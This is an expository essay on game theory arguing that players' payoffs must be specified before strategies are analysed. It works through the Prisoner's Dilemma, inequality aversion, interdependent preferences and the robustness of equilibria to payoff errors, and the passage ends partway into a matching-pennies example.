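# Specifying an agent's objective before analysing its strategy

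## Games, payoffs and objectives

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Examples include firms setting prices, bidders competing at an auction, and governments deciding whether to arm. Analysts use the theory to predict what each agent will do or to advise one of them, and either way they must first assume something about what the agents want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines the field as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes with respect to the preferences of the agents who make them.

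An agent's objective is whatever the analyst assumes its choices promote. Specifying the objective is a separate task from working out the strategy. Only a few terms are needed to keep the two apart, and a single table of dollar amounts can introduce most of them.

### A table of dollars

Two people sit in separate rooms. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and an experimenter then pays them as follows.

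| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | Row $2, Column $2 | Row $0, Column $3 |
| **Row defects** | Row $3, Column $0 | Row $1, Column $1 |

The two people are the players, conventionally named Row and Column after their places in the table. A strategy here is either "cooperate" or "defect". When play lasts several moves, a strategy names an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier choices would rule out. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, find this at odds with the everyday idea of a plan. One strategy for each player makes a strategy profile, and each of the four profiles here leads to an outcome.

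We can't yet tell what Row will do, because the table doesn't show what Row wants. Suppose for now that each player cares only about his or her own dollars and prefers more to fewer. Row then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as $3, $2, $1, $0.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others. If Column cooperates, Row gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is Row's best response in both cases. A strategy is dominant if it is better for a player than every alternative, whatever the others do. Defecting is therefore dominant for Row, and since the table is symmetrical, it is dominant for Column too. In symbols, *a* is dominant if *u*(*a*, *t*) > *u*(*b*, *t*) for every alternative *b* and every *t*, where *u*(*a*, *t*) is the player's payoff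 from playing *a* when the others play *t*. Textbooks call this strict dominance, to distinguish it from weak dominance, which permits ties. As Bonanno defines it in *Game Theory* (2015), one strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better in at least one case.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from $2 to $3 by defecting. The two cells with a lone defector are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could go from nothing to $1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from $1 to nothing. It is the only one, even though both players would prefer the cell that pays $2 each. A game with this pattern is a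 Prisoner's Dilemma.

A game can have an equilibrium even if no player has a dominant strategy. In the stag hunt, which Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen use as their opening example, two hunters have lost sight of each other and each must decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, while catching a hare takes one. Each hunter most prefers a shared stag (payoff 2), then a hare (payoff 1), then nothing (payoff 0). Each hunter's best response is to make the same choice as the other, so neither strategy is dominant and there are two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares.

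### What a payoff is

The entries in the dollar table are sums of money. A payoff is a number representing how a player ranks an outcome, all things considered, and it need not be money or track money. Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, gives the rule connecting the two: *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) if and only if the player prefers *a* to *b*. He adds that "preference indicator function" might be a better name than "payoff function". That name would probably have prevented some confusion. In his example, a traveller prefers a holiday in Havana to one in Paris or Venice and is indifferent between Paris and Venice. The analyst can assign 1 to Havana and 0 to the others, but 10 and 1 would work just as well, as would 0 and −2.

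For such numbers to exist, the ranking must be complete (the player can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (a player who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*). These two conditions are enough when the list of outcomes is finite. Neither restricts what the player may like. A rational player, in this sense, is one whose choices are consistent with one another. Osborne sets an exercise about a person who values each unit of her own income as much as two units of someone else's. Her preferences can be represented by *u*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y*, where *x* is her own income and *y* is the other person's, so her payoff depends partly on money she doesn't receive. She is indifferent between (1, 4) and (3, 0), which both give a payoff of 6, and prefers either to (2, 1), which gives 5.

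Bonanno gives an example that doesn't involve money. Doug and Ed are tied for a best-worker prize that only one person can win. Each can put in normal effort or give up family time to put in extra effort, and nobody wins unless one outworks the other. Doug's first choice is to win the prize, even if he has to give up family time. His second is for nobody to win when both put in normal effort, his third is for nobody to win when both put in extra effort, and his last is for Ed to win. Ed's ranking is the same with the names swapped. Numbering each man's outcomes from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst gives the same figures in the same cells as the dollar table, with "normal effort" in place of "cooperate". Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen use the same figures as the utilities in their Prisoner's Dilemma, "utility" being an older word that means the same as "payoff" in game theory. A reader therefore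 has to check whether a 3 in a cell stands for three dollars or for a player's favourite outcome.

A player may also care how an outcome was reached. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) attaches payoffs to whole sequences of moves, which he calls plays, and points out that two plays can end in the same sums of money and still differ for the player. He gives the example of a person who would refuse money because it had been stolen.

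### Orderings and lotteries

The analysis so far has used only the order of the payoffs. Defecting would still be dominant if Row's payoffs were 100, 99, 2 and −50 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An ordering is enough to find dominant strategies and best responses to a strategy the player knows, and to check whether a profile of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough when a player has to compare risks. Suppose a stag hunter thinks there is a probability *p* that her partner will stay with the stag. If the payoffs are 2 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for an empty bag, hunting the stag is worth 2*p* on average and hunting the hare is worth a certain 1, so she should hunt the stag if *p* is above one half. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen also give a version in which these payoffs are 100, 99 and 1. They present it as the same game, which is right so long as only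 the ranking matters. But if the payoffs are to measure how she weighs risks, hunting the stag is now worth 100*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and she should hunt it only if *p* is above 98/99, or about 99%. Both versions rank the outcomes the same way, so the ranking alone cannot determine which threshold applies to her.

Such cases call for expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built into the foundations of game theory in the 1940s. The player now has preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. If those preferences meet certain consistency conditions, there is a function *u* such that the player prefers one lottery to another exactly when it has the higher expected value of *u*, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The conditions again include completeness and transitivity. Another, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with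 the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change the preference between them.

The reference lottery is the standard method, at least in theory, for finding a player's utilities. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For an outcome in between, the player states what chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, would be exactly as good as having the middle outcome for certain. That chance is the middle outcome's utility. Suppose Row, who still cares only about his own dollars, finds $2 for certain exactly as good as an 80% chance of $3, and $1 for certain exactly as good as a 50% chance of $3. His utilities for $3, $2, $1 and $0 are then 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. An even gamble between $3 and $1 has an expected utility of 0.75, so he prefers the sure $2, although the gamble also pays $2 on average. Because he dislikes risk, his payoffs are not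 proportional to his dollars, even though he is entirely selfish.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number *k* and adding a constant *c* changes the expected value of every lottery from *E* to *kE* + *c*, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. If the player ranks at least three outcomes differently, any other kind of change will alter how he ranks some lotteries. Expected-utility numbers are thus fixed up to scale and zero point, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The size of a single number is therefore uninformative, although ratios of differences are meaningful (for Row, the utility gain from $0 to $1 is five thirds of the gain from $1 to $2). Comparing Row's 0.8 with Column's 0.5 is also meaningless, since each player's scale and zero point can be chosen separately. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen note that standard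 game theory neither makes nor needs such comparisons.

Players face lotteries whenever the game involves chance or someone randomises. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and a player can evaluate such a mixed strategy only by its expected payoff. Weibull cautions that doubt about what an opponent has done is enough to make an ordering inadequate, even if nobody randomises and there are no chance moves. He allows, however, that an ordinal approach can be extended to such doubt without the full von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

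### From protocol to game

Weibull, an economist writing about laboratory experiments, has terms for what the dollar table contains and what it lacks. A game form specifies who the players are, who moves when, what each knows when moving, and how the moves combine. A game protocol is a game form plus the material consequences, usually sums of money, of each way that play can go. A game is a game protocol plus each player's preferences over what can happen. Weibull writes it as a triple (Φ, γ, π), with Φ for the form, γ for the consequences and π for the payoffs. Bonanno makes almost the same distinction, using "game-frame" for a list of players, strategies and outcomes without preferences.

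The dollar table is a protocol. The assumption that each player cares only about his or her own dollars turned it into a game above by giving each player a ranking of the outcomes. The table does not include that assumption, and other rankings would have turned it into different games, some with different solutions.

The same rules and monetary payoffs are compatible with many different games, depending on how the players rank the outcomes. Weibull considers a simplified bargaining protocol in which one person proposes either an equal split of a sum of money or a 90/10 split, and the other may reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. This protocol has three outcomes. If neither player is ever indifferent, each can rank them in six ways, so the protocol is compatible with 36 different games. The dollar table has four outcomes, which each player can rank in 24 ways without ties,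 so it is compatible with 576. People obscure this when they speak of "the ultimatum game" or "the Prisoner's Dilemma game" after describing only the rules and the money. Weibull remarks that the ultimatum game is not a game in the theoretical sense.

### Modelling and analysing

The distinction between protocol and game concerns what an analyst has to write down. The game theorist Ken Binmore draws a related distinction between modelling a game and analysing it, which concerns the order of work. Lehtinen's *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011) gives the fullest account of it. The analyst first models the game by fixing its payoffs, the strategies open to the players and the information they have. The analyst then derives a prediction from these using a solution concept, which is a rule, such as Nash equilibrium, for selecting which strategy profiles to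 expect. Supposing that Row cares only about dollars was part of the modelling, and finding that defection is dominant was part of the analysis.

Under this division, the analyst must put every consideration that may motivate a player, apart from beliefs, into the payoffs while building the model, and must leave the payoffs alone once analysis begins. Binmore applies this rule to the economist Amartya Sen, who had stressed that people act out of sympathy for others and out of commitment. Binmore thinks such motives belong in the payoffs, so a critic who raises them halfway through the analysis is proposing a different model. Osborne similarly tells students to bring in nothing during the analysis that is absent from the model, but he adds that the analyst may have to return to the model after a strange result to find the wrong assumption. Modelling and analysis are not perfectly separate.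 Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen mention a suggestion by the philosopher Don Ross that choosing the solution concept is itself part of modelling, since the right choice may depend on how the players came by their dispositions.

### Preferences, rewards and policies

To model a game, an analyst needs information about what the players want. A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers, whether in a survey, an interview or a company's published mission. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an agent's choices, as when a customer chooses tea over coffee and the café's owner concludes that she prefers tea. Binmore goes further and defines payoffs by choices, a position Lehtinen rejects.

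Describing artificial agents requires two more terms from machine learning. The reward function is the rule that scores an agent's behaviour during training. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy is the rule the agent uses to select actions in each situation. The chess program's policy gives a move, or a set of probabilities over moves, for every position it could face. Training adjusts the policy to try to raise the score. A policy is close to what game theorists call a strategy, and it is the part of the agent that keeps operating after training ends.

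## Why payoffs have to be settled before strategy

The dollar table is a Prisoner's Dilemma for players who care only about their own dollars. Players with other preferences may behave differently under the same rules and dollar payoffs.

### Four readings of the dollar table

If both players care only about their own money, defecting is dominant and each leaves with $1.

Suppose instead that each player values a dollar for the other at *a* times a dollar of his or her own. Row's payoff is then *x* + *ay*, where *x* is Row's money and *y* is Column's. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 + 2*a* by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 3*a* by cooperating and 1 + *a* by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better if *a* is above 1/2, because it costs Row $1 and brings Column $2. When both players have an *a* above 1/2, cooperation is dominant for each and both leave with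 $2. The person in Osborne's exercise, who values one unit of her own income as much as two of someone else's, has an *a* of exactly 1/2 and would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

An altruist of this kind doesn't mind who has more. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a payoff function for people who do. For two players, *i* and *j*, it is

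*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

where *x*ᵢ is the player's own money and *x*ⱼ is the other's. As Collins, in *Distribution*, explains, α measures the dislike of having less than the other person and β the dislike of having more. The model assumes that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. With more than two players, the formula adds up the gaps between the player and everyone else and divides each total by the number of other players.

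In the dollar table, the two equal outcomes carry no penalty, so they are still worth 2 and 1. The unequal outcomes have a $3 gap, so a player who defects alone gets 3 − 3β and one who cooperates alone gets −3α. Defecting remains the best response to a defector, since 1 is more than −3α. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 3 − 3β, so cooperating is better if β is above 1/3. If both players have a β above 1/3, each does best by matching the other, as in the stag hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, as is one in which both players randomise. If both have a β below 1/3, defection is dominant for each, even if neither is selfish.

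The size of α doesn't affect that threshold, but it matters to a player who is unsure what the other will do. Suppose α is 1 and β is 1/2, and treat the payoffs as expected utilities. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 1.5*p* + (1 − *p*). He should cooperate only if *p* is above 8/9.

Row's payoffs under these different preferences are as follows. The numbers are comparable along each line but not between lines.

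| What Row cares about | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Own money plus 3/4 of Column's | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Own money and inequality (α = 1, β = 1/2) | 2 | −3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The two players may have different objectives. Suppose Row dislikes inequality, with the payoffs on the bottom line, and Column is selfish. Column defects whatever Row does, and Row's best response to a defector is to defect, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If Row assumes that Column is like him and tries for mutual cooperation, he leaves with no money and a payoff of −3, when he could have had 1 by defecting. An altruist with an *a* of 3/4 who cooperated with a selfish Column would also leave with no money, but he would prefer that outcome (2.25) to mutual defection (1.75).

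An analyst can't tell from the dollar amounts which of these pairs is in the two rooms. Selfishness is a poor default, since the evidence that Fehr and Charness (2024) review indicates that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. But Row still can't safely assume that Column is like him. He needs a better than 8/9 chance that Column will cooperate, and many people with some kind of social preference might have a β below 1/3. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that the economic environment determines whether fair or selfish people dominate equilibrium behaviour. In the dollar table, one selfish player is enough to make a fair-minded one defect, but where players can punish free riders, they maintain stable cooperation even though punishing is costly.

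Economists dispute the inequality-aversion model. Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised Fehr and Schmidt's presentation of it, and Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called that critique deeply flawed. It doesn't matter here who is right, since the formula only has to describe preferences that somebody could have.

Healy (2013), in *Epistemic Conditions for the Failure of Nash Equilibrium*, derives three possible games from the same dollar table. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another is a coordination game in which the players each get 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and nothing if they choose differently. In the third, every payoff is zero because neither player cares what happens. Every strategy profile is then an equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium rules nothing out.

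### The argument in premises

The argument for putting payoffs first is short:

1. Solution concepts take payoffs as input.
2. Different payoffs can reverse the output, even if the rules and the money stay the same.
3. So no advice or prediction is warranted until the payoffs are fixed.

The first premise is true by definition, since best responses, dominance and Nash equilibrium are all defined in terms of payoffs. One example is enough to establish the second. In the dollar table, defection is dominant for a selfish pair and cooperation is dominant for a sufficiently altruistic one. Students play a similar game in the opening lecture of Yale's introductory game theory course, according to the description on CosmoLearning. The game is a prisoners' dilemma under some plausible payoffs and a coordination problem under others, and students learn that they should decide on their goals before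 making choices.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because payoffs that *can* reverse the output won't always do so. An adviser who knows that Row is either selfish or mildly averse to inequality, with a β of 0.2, can tell him to defect without finding out which. Other errors about payoffs can be harmless for similar reasons. An analyst therefore needs to know only enough about the payoffs to exclude those that would give a different answer. This weaker conclusion still rules out the common shortcut of entering amounts of money in the table and treating them as the payoffs.

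An analyst may still go back to the model after an odd result, as Osborne allows, so "until" does not impose a timetable either. But the final prediction should follow from payoffs that the analyst has grounds to accept.

### Bad advice and bad predictions

An adviser who misjudges his client's payoffs will give bad advice. Suppose Row has an *a* of 3/4, but his adviser assumes he is selfish and tells him to defect. Whatever Column does, Row gets a dollar more than he would have by cooperating, but he likes the outcome less. His payoff is 3 instead of 3.5 if Column cooperates, and 1.75 instead of 2.25 if Column defects. Anyone who judged the advice by the money would think it had worked. Row could make the same mistake without an adviser if he assumed that money was all he wanted.

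This kind of error can occur without any altruism. Rasmusen discusses a table for American football whose entries are yards gained and lost. The economist Gordon Tullock objected that a team that is ahead may be hurt more by losing five yards than it is helped by gaining five. In that case the entries are not payoffs, because yards are only a means to what the players want. Rasmusen agrees that the obvious remedy is to change the numbers, but points out that this would require knowing how much each player values winning and how much each gain or loss of yards affects the chance of winning.

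Misjudging another player's payoffs leads to a bad prediction, but not always to bad advice. The inequality-averse Row who cooperated with a selfish Column knew what he wanted. His mistake about Column hurt him because his best response depends on what Column does. A selfish Row who made the same mistake would wrongly expect Column to cooperate, but it would not hurt him. Defecting is dominant for him, so he would defect anyway.

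Healy's experiments suggest that people often misjudge each other in this way. In 2011 he had 72 subjects play several games, including a dilemma that paid each player $10 if both cooperated and $5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the other player got $1. He also asked subjects how they valued the outcomes and how they thought their partners did. In the dilemma, only 36.1% of pairs had the same game in mind, meaning that the two subjects agreed on how each of them ranked the outcomes. In a game where both players earned most by coordinating on the same outcome, 88.9% did. Healy warns that the results may partly reflect an unreliable method of eliciting preferences.

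### Every motive goes into the payoffs

Other theorists share Binmore's rule that every motive belongs in the payoffs. Lehtinen says that game theorists and decision theorists have always wanted payoffs to describe completely what may motivate the players, citing Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens (1986) alongside Ariel Rubinstein as examples. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, similarly calls the preferences in a game "total subjective comparative evaluations".

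Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, extends the requirement beyond motives. He thinks a good model should describe the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, even if their perceptions don't match the physical rules of the world. If Row and Column both believe they will meet again, on this view a model of a single meeting is wrong, even if the experimenter doesn't plan to bring them back. Rubinstein doesn't regard game theory as an attempt to predict behaviour, so one can accept the requirement without sharing the predictive aims of most people who apply it. He gives no procedure for choosing the factors, and Lehtinen quotes him as saying that the choice takes "intuition, common sense and empirical data".

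Suppose Row would feel guilty about defecting on someone who cooperated, and would pay up to *g* dollars to avoid the feeling. His payoff from defecting alone is then 3 − *g*, and if *g* is above 1, his best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. An analyst who puts 3 in that cell, finds that defection is dominant and then adds that Row will feel too guilty to defect is using two different games in one argument. An analyst who puts 3 − *g* in the cell and then brings up guilt again counts it twice. The rule prevents both mistakes, but because analysts are free to add motives, critics can object that game theorists can fit any behaviour after the fact.

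Motives can also depend on what might have happened, as in the simplified bargaining protocol, where the responder may reject a 90/10 split. Analysts usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first. Taken by itself, the last decision is a choice between $10 and nothing, and Weibull guesses that most people who faced only that choice would take the $10. Many of the same people would reject it from a proposer who could have offered half. Weibull cites evidence from Armin Falk and colleagues that the rejection rate varies with what else the proposer could have offered. He advises writing down the payoffs for the whole protocol before solving it piece by piece.

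A player's motives may change during play. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe a man on a diet who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. The baker, who doesn't know which way he will go, can pay to spray the smell of fresh bread outside her shop. If a modeller assigns the dieter the preferences he has on leaving work, he will never buy a bun and the baker shouldn't pay for the spray. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen find this implausible, because such manipulation often succeeds. Weibull raises a similar problem about people who want their later selves to save more than they will want to when the time comes. He thinks such cases call for a revised definition of a game, in which a player's preferences may depend on the point that play has reached. An analyst could then write down one ranking for the dieter at work and another for him at the bakery door before solving the game. That works only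 if someone can foresee the change, which may not be possible when people form their goals by acting.

### Preferences that depend on each other

The rule that payoffs must exclude beliefs is awkward to apply when what a player wants depends on what he thinks the other player wants. Weibull imagines someone who is willing to share money only with a person who would do the same in her place. If the other person has the same attitude, an analyst needs each player's ranking to write down the other's. Settling payoffs first is possible only if there are payoffs to settle, which is doubtful in this case.

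Weibull illustrates the problem with a protocol suggested by the economist Alvin Roth. A fair coin decides which of two people, A and B, will divide $100. The winner either splits the money equally or keeps $90. Each wants to be generous only to someone who is also generous. If B would most like to win and split the money equally, A would also most like to win and split it equally, but if B would most like to win and keep $90, A would too. B's preferences depend on A's in the same way.

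Two pairs of rankings fit these attitudes. If both people are generous, each has the ranking that the other's generosity calls for, and both get $50. If both are selfish, each has the ranking that the other's selfishness calls for, and the coin decides who gets $90 and who gets $10. The same protocol and the same two characters therefore yield two games. The inequality-averse pair in the dollar table had one game with several equilibria, so their payoffs were settled and only their behaviour was in doubt. For A and B, even a full description of their characters does not settle the payoffs.

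Weibull's other case involves two siblings. The younger admires the elder and adopts whatever ranking the elder has. The elder wants to be different and, on learning the younger's ranking, always adopts another. If the elder has ranking *R*, the younger has *R* too, so the elder must have a ranking other than *R*, which is a contradiction. Since no pair of rankings fits both siblings, there may be no game for an analyst to solve. The pattern is much like matching pennies, except that the siblings match or differ in their preferences rather than their moves.

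Weibull replies by working out when consistent payoffs exist. He gives each player *i* a function φᵢ that takes the other players' payoffs and returns the payoffs *i* would have when facing them. Together, these functions form a function φ that takes one complete set of payoffs and returns another. A set of payoffs π\* is "interpersonally consistent" if φ(π\*) = π\*, meaning that each player's payoffs are the ones that player would have given everyone else's. Weibull adds that only a game with such payoffs can be common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

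A fixed point of a function is a point that the function maps to itself, such as π\*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a function has one if it is continuous and maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. Weibull gets a suitable set by rescaling each player's payoffs so that none is negative and they add up to 1 over all possible plays, which he can do because the scale and zero point are arbitrary. He has to assume continuity, which means that a slight change in the other players' payoffs never makes a player's own payoffs jump.

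A small example shows why jumps matter. Suppose the siblings can only go to the sea or the mountains. Since each sibling's payoffs add up to 1, we can describe them by the payoff from the sea alone, *x* for the elder and *y* for the younger. The younger copies the elder, so *y* = *x*. If the elder reacts smoothly, with *x* = 1 − *y*, the only consistent payoffs are *x* = *y* = 1/2. These payoffs define a game, but both siblings are indifferent in it, so we can't predict from it where they will go. Now suppose the elder's payoff jumps from *x* = 1 when *y* is 1/2 or less to *x* = 0 when *y* is more. Then no pair of payoffs is consistent. Weibull's elder, who always differs from a perfect imitator, must jump somewhere, because otherwise the theorem would guarantee payoffs that the two share.

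Continuity guarantees at least one consistent set of payoffs, but there may be several. To guarantee exactly one, Weibull requires φ to be a contraction, a function that brings any two sets of payoffs closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Roughly speaking, people can influence each other's preferences so long as the influence fades as it passes back and forth.

He also suggests a practical way to look for consistent rankings. An experimenter asks the subjects to rank the possible plays, tells everyone the results and asks again, until nobody wants to change their ranking. The siblings would never stop changing theirs. A and B would stop at once if both began generous or both began selfish. But if one began generous and the other selfish, they would swap rankings in every round, and the experimenter would never find either of the two games.

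Weibull acknowledges that his approach lets a player's preferences depend on what the others want but not on why they want it. Some people might be generous to anyone who is generous by nature, but not to those who are generous only in return. Their payoffs would depend on the other player's whole function φⱼ, which might in turn depend on their own, and so on without end. Weibull thinks John Harsanyi's method for games in which players don't know each other's preferences may offer a solution. Each player would have a "type" that combines preferences with beliefs about the preferences of others. But he warns that the resulting game might have a great many equilibria and be too abstract for people to say what they prefer in it.

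Segal and Sobel avoid the circle by letting the weight a player puts on an opponent's utility depend on how nice the opponent's strategy is. In the dollar table, Row's *a* might be 3/4 if Column cooperates and 1/4 if she defects. His best response would then be to cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Because Row's payoffs depend only on what Column does, the analyst can fill them all in without knowing hers. This captures much of what people mean by reciprocity, but not the case in which Row cares about Column's motives as well as her conduct.

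Weibull expects, but doesn't claim to have shown, that players' preferences don't depend on each other in many, if not most, of the protocols that matter to economists. He regards ultimatum and dictator experiments as "worst case scenarios". Where preferences do depend on each other, an analyst has to settle the players' payoffs together. The siblings example shows that this isn't always possible, but it doesn't provide a way to predict behaviour without payoffs, because a solution concept can't be applied without them.

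## Which errors in the payoffs change the prediction

An analyst rarely knows the players' payoffs exactly. Many errors make no difference to the prediction, but a few matter however small they are.

### Errors that cancel out

Multiplying a player's payoffs by any positive number doesn't change what the player prefers. Best responses also stay the same if we add an amount that depends only on what the others do, because the player's own choice can't affect it. Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be Row's payoff from playing *s* when Column plays *t*, and let *v*(*s*, *t*) = *ku*(*s*, *t*) + *c*(*t*), with *k* positive. For any two of Row's strategies, the difference in *v* is *k* times the difference in *u*, so whichever is better under *u* is better under *v*. Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in the two games are related in this way.

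Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that no other way of converting each player's payoffs cell by cell preserves best responses in every game. Other conversions may still preserve them in a particular game. In the dollar table, for example, the order of the payoffs is enough to make defecting dominant, so any conversion that keeps that order leaves the prediction unchanged.

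Strategically equivalent payoffs lead to the same prediction, but the predicted outcome can be good for the players under one set of payoffs and bad under another. Suppose the players are selfish and we subtract 2 from a player's payoff in the dollar table whenever the other player cooperates. This gives the following payoffs, with Row's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
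| **Row cooperates** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still dominant and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But both players now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and neither does better in any other cell. Since cooperating brings the other player $2, the subtraction describes players who get nothing out of money that the other hands them. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell them from the selfish pair, but a rule forcing everyone to cooperate would help the selfish pair and harm this one.

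### Right predictions from a wrong objective

Suppose the analyst thinks Row wants as much money as possible, but Row actually wants to finish as far ahead of Column as possible. His payoff is then his lead over her, which is 0 if they make the same choice, 3 if only he defects and −3 if only he cooperates. Defecting is still dominant for him, so the analyst's prediction that he will defect is correct.

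For this table, mistaking Row's objective happens not to change the prediction. Cooperating lowers Row's money by $1 and his lead by $3, whatever Column does. His lead equals 3 times his money, minus 6 when Column cooperates and minus 3 when she defects, so maximising money and maximising the lead are strategically equivalent here. The same holds for any player who values the other's dollars at *a* times his own, as long as *a* is below 1/2, because cooperating lowers his payoff by 1 − 2*a* whatever Column does. A purely selfish player has an *a* of 0, and one who wants the largest lead has an *a* of −1.

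The two objectives lead to different behaviour if we add an option. Suppose each player gets $3 for turning up and, after the usual choices, may burn $1 of their own money to destroy $2 of the other's. A selfish player never does this, but a player who wants the largest lead always does, because it adds $1 to the lead. Both kinds of player still defect, but two selfish players leave with $4 each, while two who want the largest lead leave with $1 each.

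An analyst who assumes the wrong objective could also misjudge the effect of incentives. If the experimenter raises the payment for mutual cooperation from $2 to $4, cooperating becomes a selfish player's best response to a cooperator, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. For players who care about their lead, mutual cooperation is still worth 0 and defecting alone is still worth 3, so the extra money doesn't change their choice. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence for the assumed objective unless rival objectives would have led to a different prediction.

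### The margin rule

Most errors in the payoffs don't cancel out, but small ones may still leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose that in the analyst's model any player who abandons a certain equilibrium alone loses at least *d*, where *d* is positive. If every payoff in the model differs from the true one by less than *d*/2, the same strategies are an equilibrium of the true game.

To prove this, let *u* be a player's payoff in the model and *v* the true payoff. Let *e* be the equilibrium and *f* the profile that results if this player alone switches. We know that *u*(*e*) − *u*(*f*) ≥ *d*. The errors are smaller than *d*/2, so *v*(*e*) > *u*(*e*) − *d*/2 and *v*(*f*) < *u*(*f*) + *d*/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

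*v*(*e*) − *v*(*f*) > *u*(*e*) − *u*(*f*) − *d* ≥ 0

and the player still loses by switching. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games*, prove this rule and show that *d*/2 is the best possible bound when *d* is the smallest loss from any such switch. If the equilibrium is worth slightly more than *d*/2 less than the analyst thinks, and the cheapest deviation is worth the same amount more, the player gains by deviating.

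In the dollar table, a selfish player who alone abandons mutual defection loses $1, so *d* is 1 and payoff errors below 50 cents don't change the prediction. (Arditti and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma example doesn't halve *d*, which would make the margin the full dollar.) Defecting also pays $1 more than cooperating when the other player cooperates, so defection stays dominant under errors of that size.

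The margin rule allows for the worst case, in which the errors at the equilibrium and at the deviation push in opposite directions, so larger errors often leave the prediction unchanged. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with a β of 0.2 values defecting alone at 2.4 instead of 3, an error of 0.6. Defecting is still dominant, because the formula leaves the value of mutual cooperation at 2 and the single error has to exceed the whole gap of 1 to matter. The error is 3β, so it reaches 1 at the earlier threshold of 1/3, above which mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. Errors small enough to satisfy the margin rule can't remove an equilibrium, but they can create new ones.

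If errors are random, an analyst can calculate how often they change the result. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) does this for two-player games in which the players themselves unknowingly receive payoffs distorted by random noise. Suppose each of Row's four payoffs in the selfish game has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 cents. Each of the two comparisons that make defecting dominant has about a 92% chance of still holding, so defecting remains dominant for him about 85% of the time.

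The rule is no use if players choose from a continuous range, such as any price or quantity, because a slight deviation may barely lower a player's payoff. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, point out that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can upset any equilibrium in such games. The change may be tiny but very steep, so that a player gains by moving slightly. They propose comparing the slopes of the payoffs instead of their values. The equilibria that survive small changes in slope are at corners of the range of actions, where any move away lowers a player's payoff at a definite rate. One example is a firm that produces nothing because even the first unit would lose money.

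### When players randomise

In a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between the strategies that he or she mixes, so *d* is zero and the margin rule gives no protection against errors. Each player's mixture has to make the *other* player indifferent, so an error in Row's payoffs changes Column's predicted behaviour rather than Row's.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested this with three versions of matching pennies that subjects played only once. The money amounts were as follows, with Row's first:

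| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *X*, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

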